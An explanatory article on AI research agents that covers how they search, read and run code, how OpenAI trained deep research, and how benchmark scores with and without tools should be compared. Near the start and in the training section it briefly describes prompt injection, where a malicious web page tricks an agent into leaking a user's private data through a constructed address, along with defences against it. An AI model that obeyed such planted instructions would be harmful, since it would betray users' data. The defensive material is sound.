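# AI research agents as evidence of what search and code execution add to a model

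## What research agents are and how they work

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and running small programs, often for many minutes, before it writes an answer or a report with citations. Google opened one to paying subscribers in December 2024, and OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI and Anthropic had released their own by the middle of 2025. These systems scored far higher on some hard exams than earlier chatbots had, and people disagree about why. Access to search and code may have let the underlying models use abilities they already had. But the companies also trained the models further, the systems use much more computing on each question, and a system with a browser can sometimes find the test answers online. Weighing these explanations requires knowing the parts of such a system and which of them a company changes when it gives a model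 tools.

### Model, tools and harness

A research agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing fragment by fragment. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. On its own, such a model can draw only on its training and what the user types. It cannot look up yesterday's news, and it does long division by writing out digits, which can lead to mistakes.

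A tool is an outside function that the model can call. The model writes a short request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of Python code. Ordinary software carries out the request, so the model doesn't access the web directly. The software then adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model continues writing.

The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It passes tool results to the model, manages how much earlier material stays in view, and sets limits such as the number of minutes or searches a question may take. Some of its rules exist for safety. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for its research agent, describes a rule that stops the agent from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself. Without that rule, a malicious web page could trick the model into sending a user's private data to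 a stranger by including it in an address. The product also contains a second model, a version of o3-mini, used only to summarise the first model's written reasoning.

A research agent is a reasoning model with tools for searching, reading pages and usually running code, inside a harness that lets it use them many times before it answers.

### The working loop

The commercial products are closed, but Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, published a loop of this kind in full. They started from Open Deep Research, a free program that hardly loops. The model turns the user's question into one search query, the software opens the top-ranked page, and the model answers from that page. This works when a single page can answer the question. Their extended version, ODR+, goes through most of the stages of the commercial agents.

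A research agent begins with a plan. It first prompts the model to pick out the most specific constraints in the question (names, dates, places, numbers), then prompts it again to write a few simpler sub-questions around them. In Google's Deep Research, the user sees the plan and can revise it before the search starts, as Citron (2024) explained in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*.

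ODR+ next takes a sub-question from the queue and sends it to a search engine. Allabadi and colleagues noticed that the same query returned pages in a different order each time, so their program sends it several times and keeps the addresses that appear most often. This variation in search results alone can make two runs of the same agent on the same question differ.

The software then fetches each page as plain text, and the model extracts only the passages that are relevant to the sub-question and fit the constraints. ODR+ stores each extract with the page's address, which allows the agent to cite it later.

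After each round of reading, the model reviews everything found so far and fills in a short form with a proposed answer to the sub-question if there is one, a confidence level, the constraints now satisfied, and any follow-up questions. The follow-up questions join the queue, so the plan changes as evidence comes in. For example, if a search for a person turns up a former name, the next search uses it. When the question calls for a figure that no page states, an agent with a code tool writes a small program to compute it. ODR+ lacks this step, but OpenAI's agent and many others have it.

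ODR+ stops when the model reports an answer with more than low confidence, when the model advises against going on, when no sub-questions remain, or when the agent reaches a limit on time or rounds. The first two conditions depend on the model's own assessment of the evidence, which can be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), that its agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately and could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour.

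Last, the model writes the answer from its notes and attaches sources to its statements. The extract stored with a source's address may not support the finished sentence. The model can also cite something it never opened, so even a polished report can contain wrong or invented citations.

In ODR+, programmers fixed the order of these stages, and the model produces the content of each. Some systems divide the work further among several models with set roles, such as a planner and a writer. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) describes the alternative, a single agent that chooses each action itself based on what it has seen. OpenAI built its product this way. The difference matters to the argument about tools because a scripted harness can use an unaltered model, whereas an agent that chooses its own steps well has usually been trained to do so, which means its developers have changed the model as well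 as the software around it.

### One question from start to finish

Among the questions OpenAI gives in the system card to show why a research agent needs to run code is what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. The company published no transcript, but a careful run could go like this:

1. *Plan.* Two numbers are needed, Sweden's gold medals and all gold medals.
2. *Search:* "2012 Summer Olympics medal table". The table has Sweden in 37th place with one gold, four silver and three bronze medals. The bottom row gives a total of 303 golds.
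3. *Read on.* The text above the table speaks of 302 medal events. With one gold for each event the total should be 302, so something is off by one.
4. *Revise the plan and search:* "2012 Olympics event two gold medals". The men's 120 kg freestyle wrestling now has two gold medallists, Komeil Ghasemi of Iran and Bilyal Makhov of Russia, after doping disqualifications. That accounts for the extra medal.
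5. *Search:* "Sweden gold medal London 2012". Fredrik Lööf and Max Salminen won the Star class in sailing. Two sailors stood on the podium, but the medal table counts a team's win as one gold.
6. *Compute.* The model sends the code tool a few lines:

```python
sweden = 1
for total in (302, 303):
    print(total, round(100 * sweden / total, 2))
```

7. *Decide.* The program prints 0.33 for both totals. The discrepancy makes no difference to two decimal places, and there is no reason to search further.
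8. *Write and cite.* Sweden won about 0.33% of the gold medals, one of 303, with a link to the medal table and a note on the wrestling event.

Search helps much more than code execution here, because officials went on reallocating medals for years after the Games, and a model that answers from memory may have learned an older table. The code adds almost nothing, since any reasoning model can divide one by 303. A harder example in the system card is finding the average rainfall in July 2023 across California, Washington and Oregon taken together. A program can average the figures without arithmetic errors, but the agent's model must first choose whether to weight the three states equally or by area.

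### How OpenAI trained deep research

OpenAI's product, called deep research, uses an early version of the company's reasoning model o3 that was trained further for browsing. This training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a grade, and is adjusted slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI created new collections of browsing tasks for reinforcement learning, according to the system card. Some tasks had a known answer, so grading meant comparing the model's response with it. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of things that a good response must contain or avoid. Human graders could not have kept up with the volume of responses, so OpenAI used another model to grade them, which reasons in written steps before it gives a mark.

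A single training attempt runs roughly as follows: the model receives a task, searches, clicks, scrolls, opens files and runs Python, then writes its response. The grader checks the response against the answer or the rubric, and the training procedure adjusts the model according to the grade. If looking for official statistics when the first source is a forum post raises grades, training strengthens that habit without anyone having to write a rule for it. OpenAI says the model learned in this way to plan a multi-step search, backtrack, and react to what it found.

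Developers call this end-to-end training because the model is graded on the finished result and works out for itself how to get there. Three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, made the case for this method in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. They cited an old lesson of machine learning, "you get what you optimize for," and argued that a system trained directly for the outcome will do much better than one assembled from separate models. They were defending their own method, and testing their claim would require comparing models that have the same tools, with and without this training.

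The Python tool runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection. OpenAI cut the connection because code with direct access to the web could pose security risks. Unless the data come in a file, the model therefore has to copy figures from web pages into its program. If it misreads a figure, the result can look precise but be wrong.

OpenAI also reused the safety data from o1's training and added new examples for browsing, including some meant to teach the model to ignore instructions planted in web pages. In its description of the training, OpenAI does not say how many tasks it used, how they were split between the two kinds, or how much computing the training took.

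Deep research had a newer underlying model than o1, special training, tools, and far more time to work on each question. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain a higher score for deep research than for o1.

### From separate products to general models

Language models could search the web by 2021, when OpenAI's WebGPT sent queries to Bing and cited what it found, but WebGPT handled only single questions. A wave of research agent products began on 11 December 2024, when Google added Deep Research to the paid version of its Gemini assistant. After the user approved its research plan, Deep Research searched for a few minutes, used what it learned to start new searches, and produced a report with links.

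OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with an agent that took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report. Because each report needed so much computing, OpenAI at first offered the agent only to subscribers on its most expensive personal plan, with a limit of 100 queries a month. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got access on 25 February. In April OpenAI added a lighter version, based on the smaller o4-mini model, which takes over once a user has used up the month's allowance of the full version. Two people who report on "deep research" from that spring may therefore have used different models. Perplexity, xAI and Anthropic released their own research agents in the first half of 2025.

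On 16 April 2025, OpenAI introduced o3 and o4-mini, general reasoning models with the same tools. According to OpenAI (2025), they can search the web, run Python, analyse files and work on images while they reason, typically answering in under a minute. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach them when to use a tool as well as how. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's, and the model can search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain what drives the prediction. The user has not asked for research or picked a special mode. These models made it easier to measure what tools add, because a tester can switch a single model's tools on and off instead of comparing two products.

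In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that could act on websites. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, the interviewer attributed the advance to tools that share one state, which lets the agent move between a visual browser, plain text and code without losing its place.

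By late 2026, ChatGPT no longer offers o3, and people can use research agents in several ways. ChatGPT users can still choose deep research as a mode. Since an update in February 2026, they can connect it to other apps, restrict its searches to trusted sites, and interrupt a run to redirect it. Google also offers its agent to software developers, who can build it into their own applications. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes a version that runs on Gemini 3 Pro and was trained with reinforcement learning for multi-step searches. A general assistant may also search and run code without being asked when a question seems to need it.

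### Three tests, and what counts as solving a question

Much of the evidence about research agents comes from three sets of questions, all with short answers that are easy to check.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), or HLE, is a test of expert academic knowledge, with 2,500 questions collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest ask for an exact short answer. One asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Before a question could go to human reviewers, several leading models had to fail it; more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. The rules also excluded anything that a simple search would answer. They did allow questions on very specific knowledge, such as precise historical details or local customs, and the right specialist publication may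 well contain the answers to these. It is therefore hard to say in advance how much search should help on HLE. When OpenAI launched deep research, soon after the test first appeared, it counted over 3,000 questions and reported a score of 26.6% with browsing and Python switched on. Phan and colleagues cautioned that even high accuracy would not by itself suggest that a system can do research on its own, because the test consists of closed academic problems.

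*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests practical tasks with 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, sorted into three levels by the number of steps and tools required. An easy question asks for the enrolment figure that a US government website lists for a clinical trial on acne patients. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system must identify the smaller figure, find that person's astronaut group, and say which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was. Other questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales from which the system must total the food sales, excluding drinks. People needed about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the most complex. Mialon and colleagues point out that a system may have memorised a piece of evidence or may retrieve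 it from the web, and the score does not distinguish the two.

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, tests persistence in searching. The question writers worked backwards from the answer. They picked a person, place or thing, chose several properties that together single it out, and asked what has them all. The answer to one question is a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent over thirty years in law enforcement. Finding the series may mean going through dozens of casts, but checking a proposed answer takes only a few minutes. The writers kept a question only if another person could not answer it within ten minutes and existing models, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of deep research, also failed.

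A test built this way should show a large benefit from search almost by design, because a model is unlikely to have memorized many of the answers in the form the questions need. Scores also depend on the search engine, which changes over time. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes a variant called BrowseComp-Plus that addresses this by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. People have verified that some of these documents support the answers, and the others were chosen because they look relevant but aren't.

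On all three tests, a score also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would therefore have a pass@5 of about 67%. Real results fit this formula less neatly. For example, a system that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others would have a pass@k of 50% for any k.

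Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the k attempts, which a user without a tester's answer key usually cannot do. Some developers therefore also report a consensus score, in which the system answers the same question many times and only its most common answer counts. OpenAI reported deep research's GAIA results for a single attempt and for the consensus of 64. Choosing an answer by consensus requires no answer key, but it takes 64 times as many runs as a single attempt.

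## The claim that tools unlock ability, and how to test it

The strongest form of the claim that tools unlock ability is that a language model learns far more in training than it can show when answering from memory. On this view, a search engine, a Python interpreter or more room to reason lets the model apply what it has learned, so it performs like a much larger model at a small fraction of the cost of training one. If this is right, scores measured without tools understate what existing models can do. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress depend on this claim.

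### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure gains of this kind. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as tool use, better prompts and choosing among several candidate answers. A percentage point on a maths exam is hard to compare with a point on a reading test, so they converted each improvement into the extra training computing that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it as follows:

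1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C and record its score.
2. Add the technique and record the new, higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the computing needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the improved model does as well as a plain one trained with five times the computing.

One of their estimates concerns Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and training Toolformer's underlying model took about 1.5 × 10^22. The ratio is about 21, which Davidson and colleagues report as a gain of more than 20. This is a lower bound because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching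 it. Teaching the model to use its tools took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. On translation, the gain was about 1, because Toolformer showed no significant improvement although it had a translator.

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they warned that individual estimates were noisy and that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in ways other than size.

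A bigger problem for the claim about tools is that Toolformer's developers changed the model as well as giving it tools. The estimate for WebGPT, OpenAI's early browsing model, combines the effects of even more changes. On a test of truthfulness, turning a small version of GPT-3 into WebGPT improved it more than a 220-fold increase in training compute did. But WebGPT also trained on human demonstrations and submitted the best of several answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the browser.

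Later researchers have mostly refined the measure or applied it to other things. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a direct experiment of the kind the 2023 review lacked, using a scaled-down GPT-2, but the experiment tested changes to the model's design, not tools. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lets the gain vary with training compute because some improvements are worth more in large models than in small ones, which is a reason not to apply Toolformer's figure of 20 to a current model. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to extrapolate from the 2023 review but concluded that there was too little data and that its own notion of an "average task" was ill-defined.

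The most useful follow-up for research agents is *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the assumption that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The central estimate was a gain of about tenfold. Because testers could switch the newer model's extended thinking on and off, Epoch AI could also attribute roughly equal parts of the gain to the training and to the longer thinking, which is about 3.2 times from each because the gains multiply. The split is rough because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so the part credited to training includes some extra computing done while answering.

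### "Unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the term "unhobbling" in 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models have great raw ability but are "hobbled in all sorts of dumb ways". Unhobbling means removing these handicaps, which he described as "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools". His examples include step-by-step reasoning, training from human feedback, longer context windows, web browsing and running code.

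For evidence, Aschenbrenner cited gains of 5 to 30 times from a survey of such techniques, and results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's tasks, the base GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time, the version OpenAI released 20%, and a later version with better training, tools and surrounding software nearly 40%. The improvement is impressive for systems built on a single base model, but each version after the first combined several changes. Aschenbrenner called unhobbling the hardest source of progress to quantify.

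He expected a large part of future gains to come from giving models more time to think. Models in 2024 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought, and he asked what they might do with millions. He pointed to the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computing during play could replace 10 times more computing in training. The idea that language models would follow the same pattern was a guess.

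One handicap on Aschenbrenner's list was that a model could not research a problem on its own and write a long report. OpenAI released deep research eight months after the list was published. His prediction held up well, but OpenAI used a newer model and trained it specially for browsing, so the product does not show that GPT-4 already had the ability.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, applies similar thinking to nearly all training after a model's initial phase. It argues that this later training extracts performance that is already there, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season getting more out of the same chassis. Its example is a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 while most of its initial training stayed the same. But the later training could also have taught the model new things, and a higher average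 does not separate the two effects.

### Three changes in one score

A launch announcement typically compares a new research agent with an older chatbot. The two may differ in their tools, their training and the computing used for each answer, as deep research and o1 did. We can separate these factors by writing the score as S(w, t, c), where w is the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), t is 1 with tools and 0 without, and c is the computing used for each answer.

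The tool gain changes only t:

Tool gain = S(w, 1, c) − S(w, 0, c)

The share of errors removed compares that gain with the room for improvement:

Share of errors removed = tool gain ÷ (1 − S(w, 0, c))

Suppose a chatbot scores 20% on a test, and the same model scores 26% when the company gives it search and code execution. Training in tool use raises the score to 38%, and more computing power raises it to 50%. Adding tools to the unchanged model gained only 6 points, which removed 7.5% of its errors (6 ÷ 80). If the company announces a jump from 20% to 50%, readers may credit all 30 points to tools.

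The share of errors removed helps in comparing tool gains between models that start from different levels. Going from 20% to 25% and from 90% to 95% are both gains of 5 points, but the first removes about 6% of the errors and the second removes half.

Both measures are net figures, because tools can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that crops and enlarges parts of an image. A model with no previous training on the tool averaged 48.4% without it and 42.2% with it. Including the tool's description in the prompt while blocking its use lowered the score to 42.6%. A newer model that had already been trained on the tool rose from 53.0% without it to 61.2% with it. A useful tool can therefore show a low or negative gain when the model isn't used to it.

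Computation is the hardest of the three to hold constant. Every search adds text for the model to read, so an attempt with tools usually uses more computation than one without. A fair test would let the model without tools use the same amount for longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

Longer reasoning can replace some of what a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models without a harness learned to reproduce the results of a model with one. Models of the same size performed worse than the original system, but larger models and longer written reasoning narrowed or closed the gap.

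### The two-by-two design

If computing is held constant, a tester can separate the effect of tools from the effect of training by measuring four scores. The numbers below continue the invented example, and only the 28% for the trained model without tools is new.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 26% |
| Model trained to use tools | 28% | 38% |

The top row is the direct test of the claim, since the weights are the same and only the tools differ. The left column shows that training improved the model by 8 points even without tools. The bottom row shows that tools add 10 points after training, 4 more than before it. Those 4 points come from tools and training working together, so assigning them to either one would be arbitrary. The gain attributed to tools is therefore 6 points if the tools are added before training and 10 if they are added after.

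Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, ran this design on a small maths model with Python as the tool. The trained model did much worse when they took code execution away, apparently because it had come to rely on it. Its score without tools (the lower left cell) may therefore understate its ability, which would make the tool gain in the bottom row look too large.

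One way to test whether tools unlock ability is to train a separate model the same way but without tools. Ma and colleagues did this for their image tests. The models trained without tools scored 64.4% and 67.8%, against 63.6% and 68.1% for the models trained with the tool, so most of what the training taught was general skill at the task. By their measure, over 70% of the change during training showed up even with the tool switched off. Their study covers only cropping and zooming, and search may well behave differently.

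*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar four-way comparison for maths, but describes the trained model without tools as having had ordinary reinforcement learning. That cell therefore serves as a check on training in general, and readers need to know which kind of model it contains before subtracting one score from another.

### What would count for and against the claim

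The best evidence that tools unlock ability would be a large improvement when a model is given tools without further training, using the same amount of compute, on many kinds of questions for which it already has the necessary facts. If the improvement appears only after training, the evidence is weaker, but the claim could still be true, because training might only make the model more likely to choose an approach it could already carry out.

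Bai and colleagues also compared their models by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. With enough attempts, the original model, told only that it could write code, solved more problems than the model trained to use code. This suggests that many of the solutions were already within the original model's reach and that training made them more reliable. The result is good evidence for hidden ability in maths, but two of the four tests use problems from a competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can get some of them right by luck over many attempts.

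The claim would be weaker if tools added nothing to the original model, if the trained model scored almost as well without them, or if a model without tools caught up when given the same amount of computing. It would also be weaker if the gain came from knowledge someone else put into the harness. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that harnesses GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself improved its scores somewhat, while those written by stronger models improved them far more. Some of the ability that the better harnesses seemed to unlock may have come from the models that wrote them. Test answers found online would also make the model seem more capable than it is.

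### Tasks that are impossible without tools

Suppose a test consists of questions about who won elections held last week. A model scores close to 0% without search and 95% with it. The tool gain is about 95 points, and search removes about 95% of the errors. But a much weaker model that can type a query and copy a name from a news page would do almost as well. The large gain shows that the model can look something up, but it is little evidence of any deeper ability that had gone unused.

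Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of this case. They imagine a box that assigns a random string of m binary digits to each question. A model that can consult the box gets the string every time. Without the box, the same model can only guess, and it succeeds with probability 2^−m, or about one in a million for 20 digits. Lin and Xu use this to prove that tools let a model do things it otherwise could not. The proof is sound, but the box supplies the answer in this example.

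Their other argument fits the idea of unlocking much better. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few lines of code, but a model working in words would have to write out every check and would run out of context. The model already knows the method, and the tool carries it out. Davidson and colleagues make the related point that their own measure, compute-equivalent gain, has no meaning for a task that no plain model could do, however much training it had.

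*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an image tool gives a model new information or only helps it process what it already has. A model usually receives a reduced version of a picture, which may have lost small details. The test runs each tool on this reduced version instead of the original. If the tool's output still leads the model to the right answer, the necessary information was already in the reduced version. If it doesn't, the tool had supplied new information from the original.

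The researchers then looked for questions that a model trained with tools could answer without using them, but that a similar model trained without tools could not answer. When the tool had only processed information, as many as 19% of the questions fit this description, though the share fell to 14% by the end of training. When the tool had supplied new information, the share stayed at about 2%, which is no more than noise. Giving the model a sharper image removed most of the difference.

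A tester could check what search adds by pasting the relevant page into the prompt. If the model then answers correctly without tools, it lacked the information, not the skill to use it, although finding the page can take skill too. A single score gain from tools on Humanity's Last Exam combines the effects of added information and added skill, since only some of its questions depend on an obscure fact.

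## Exam scores of the same model with and without tools

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, almost three times o1's 9.1%. Deep research was the only system in the launch table with tools (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) quoted a forecast that models could saturate the exam within 12 months, but a year later the best systems with tools scored about 55%, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a list compiled from developers' own reports.

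### Splitting the jump from 9.1% to 26.6%

The launch table has no score for deep research without tools. The nearest substitute is o3, which OpenAI released ten weeks later and which scored 20.3% without tools and 24.9% with browsing and Python. These two scores divide the increase from o1 to deep research into three steps: from o1 to o3 without tools, from o3 without tools to o3 with tools, and from o3 with tools to deep research.

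| System | Score | Step | Part of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, no tools | 9.1% | | |
| o3, no tools | 20.3% | +11.2 points | 64% |
| o3, browsing and Python | 24.9% | +4.6 points | 26% |
| Deep research | 26.6% | +1.7 points | 10% |

By this estimate, nearly two-thirds of the jump came from replacing o1 with a newer model, and about a quarter came from giving that model tools. The last 1.7 points would have to come from deep research's special training in browsing and its much longer working time, but a gap that small could be due to chance. For a score near 20%, Phan and colleagues report a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, and the difference between two such scores is less certain than either score.

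The released o3 is only a proxy for the model behind deep research, though, which was an early version of o3. Some of the 20.3% may come from training that the early version lacked. If the early version would have scored 15% without tools, then tools, browsing training and extra time together would account for 11.6 points of the 17.5-point jump, and the newer model would account for only a third.

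The exam also biases the comparison, because Phan and colleagues considered only questions that o1 and other models had failed. o1's score is therefore low partly because of how the questions were chosen. A newer model that was not used to choose them would score somewhat higher than o1 even if it were no better.

In April 2025 Phan and colleagues cut the exam to its final 2,500 questions, partly by removing ones that were easy to look up. They ran models with and without search, picked out the questions that only the searching models got right, and removed those whose answers human checkers could easily find with a web search. This is sensible for an exam of expertise, but it removes some of the questions on which search helps most. Deep research took the exam before the cut, and OpenAI released o3 two weeks after it. The 4.6 points may therefore understate what search contributed to deep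 research's score in February, and tool gains on the final exam probably understate what search would add on expert questions in general.

### Thirteen pairs from 2025 and 2026

Developers have since reported both scores for many models. The table below covers the full exam, including the questions with images. R&D World collected the scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models from the developers' documents, and Vellum reproduced the scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's launch table. The scores for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Anthropic's comparison of four models on Phan and colleagues' exam. Grok 4's score without tools comes from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and its score with tools comes from Zoom's list. Gemini 3 Pro's two scores come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and from Zoom.

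| Model | Released | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 14.3% | 17.7% | 3.4 | 4% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 20.3% | 24.9% | 4.6 | 6% |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
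| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Second half of 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Second half of 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

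Every model scored 3 to 13 points higher with tools. These gains are all smaller than the 17.5-point gap between o1 and deep research, and every model already reached well over half of its score with tools when working without them.

Points gained and the share of errors removed can rank models differently. Tools raised o3's score slightly more than Fable 5.1's (4.6 points against 4.1). But without tools o3 got about 80% of the questions wrong and Fable 5.1 got 39% wrong, so tools removed nearly twice as large a share of Fable 5.1's errors. Grok 4 gained 13.2 points and Mythos Preview 7.9, yet the share of errors removed was about 18% for both. Points better indicate how many more questions a user would get answered. Comparing models by share assumes that all errors are equally easy to remove, although the questions that a strong model still gets wrong are probably the hardest.

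Tools raised the scores of OpenAI's models by under 5 points in April 2025 and by 12 in March 2026, even though scores without tools had roughly doubled, leaving fewer errors to fix. Better training in tool use, longer searches or better harnesses could explain the larger gain. The gain for Anthropic's models then fell from 13.1 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.1 for Fable 5.1. Errors in the exam's answer key could produce this decline, so it isn't clear evidence that strong models need tools less.

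All of these models had some training in tool use before anyone measured the gain, so every pair belongs to the bottom row of the two-by-two design. The table doesn't show how much a model without that training would have gained from the same tools.

### Text-only scores and search alone

Some developers report scores only on the 2,158 questions without images. On these, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 44.9% with tools, according to Zoom, and 23.9% without them, according to Moonshot. With this 21-point gain, errors fell by 28%, more than for any model in the table above.

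Kimi K2 Thinking should not be ranked first in that table, because its score is for the text-only questions, which can be much easier than the image questions for a model that reads images poorly. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several agents at once, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions and 44.4% on the full exam. If both figures come from the same run, it answered about 1,094 text questions correctly and 1,110 questions overall, so it got only about 16 of the 342 image questions right. The same calculation for Moonshot's later Kimi K2.6 gives about 150 correct image answers. Because this number varies so much between models, no fixed correction can convert a text-only score into a full-exam score.

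Most of the pairs also combine search with code execution. Gemma 4, a family of small downloadable models, is an exception because Google reports its scores with search as the only tool. The larger of two versions rose from 19.5% to 26.5% and the smaller from 8.7% to 17.2%. The smaller model gained more points (8.5 against 7.0), but search removed about 9% of each model's errors. Both gains were larger than the 4.6 points o3 gained from search and Python together. Google and OpenAI used different harnesses a year apart, so this doesn't show that Python is useless on the exam, but it makes it hard to argue that o3's gain was the most that tools could add at that level.

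### The newest models

Towards the end of 2026, fewer models have published scores both with and without tools. OpenAI's launch table for *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57.2% with tools and no score without them. That is below Fable 5.1's score without tools, although GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on many of the other tests in the table, including a very hard mathematics test.

For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind reports scores on a different test, HLE-Diamond, on which Gemini 4 Neon scored 71.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.9% and GPT-6.2 Sol 64.0%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools and now lists the original exam among its legacy tests. Running both halves with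 search and then with code would help show what each tool adds, because search should help mainly on the knowledge questions and code mainly on the reasoning questions.

### What else changes when the tools go on

The published pairs hold the model's weights constant, but not its computing.

Anthropic describes testing Opus 4.6 with and without tools. Without tools, the model reasons and then answers. With tools, it can search, fetch pages and run code, and it can call its tools from inside a program. Whenever its working text reaches 50,000 tokens (fragments of words), the testing software has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The model can use up to 3 million tokens on a single question. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had a model review the transcripts for copied answers.

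The 13.1 points for Opus 4.6 therefore include the effect of a much larger token allowance. Anthropic's BrowseComp results suggest that this allowance affects scores. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved accuracy substantially, although most questions used far less than the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did not benefit from a higher limit. Nobody has published the obvious control for Humanity's Last Exam, which is to let the model reason, summarise and continue for 3 million tokens without tools. Extra reasoning could not supply an obscure fact, but it might produce a good part of the gain on the mathematics questions.

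The graders also differ. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark Opus 4.6's answers and Opus 4.6 to mark Mythos Preview's, while Phan and colleagues use OpenAI's o3-mini. A strict or lenient grader affects a model's scores both with and without tools, so much of its effect cancels out of the tool gain. The effect remains when one developer's score is subtracted from another's, as in the Grok 4 pair, whose two figures were obtained for the table in different ways.

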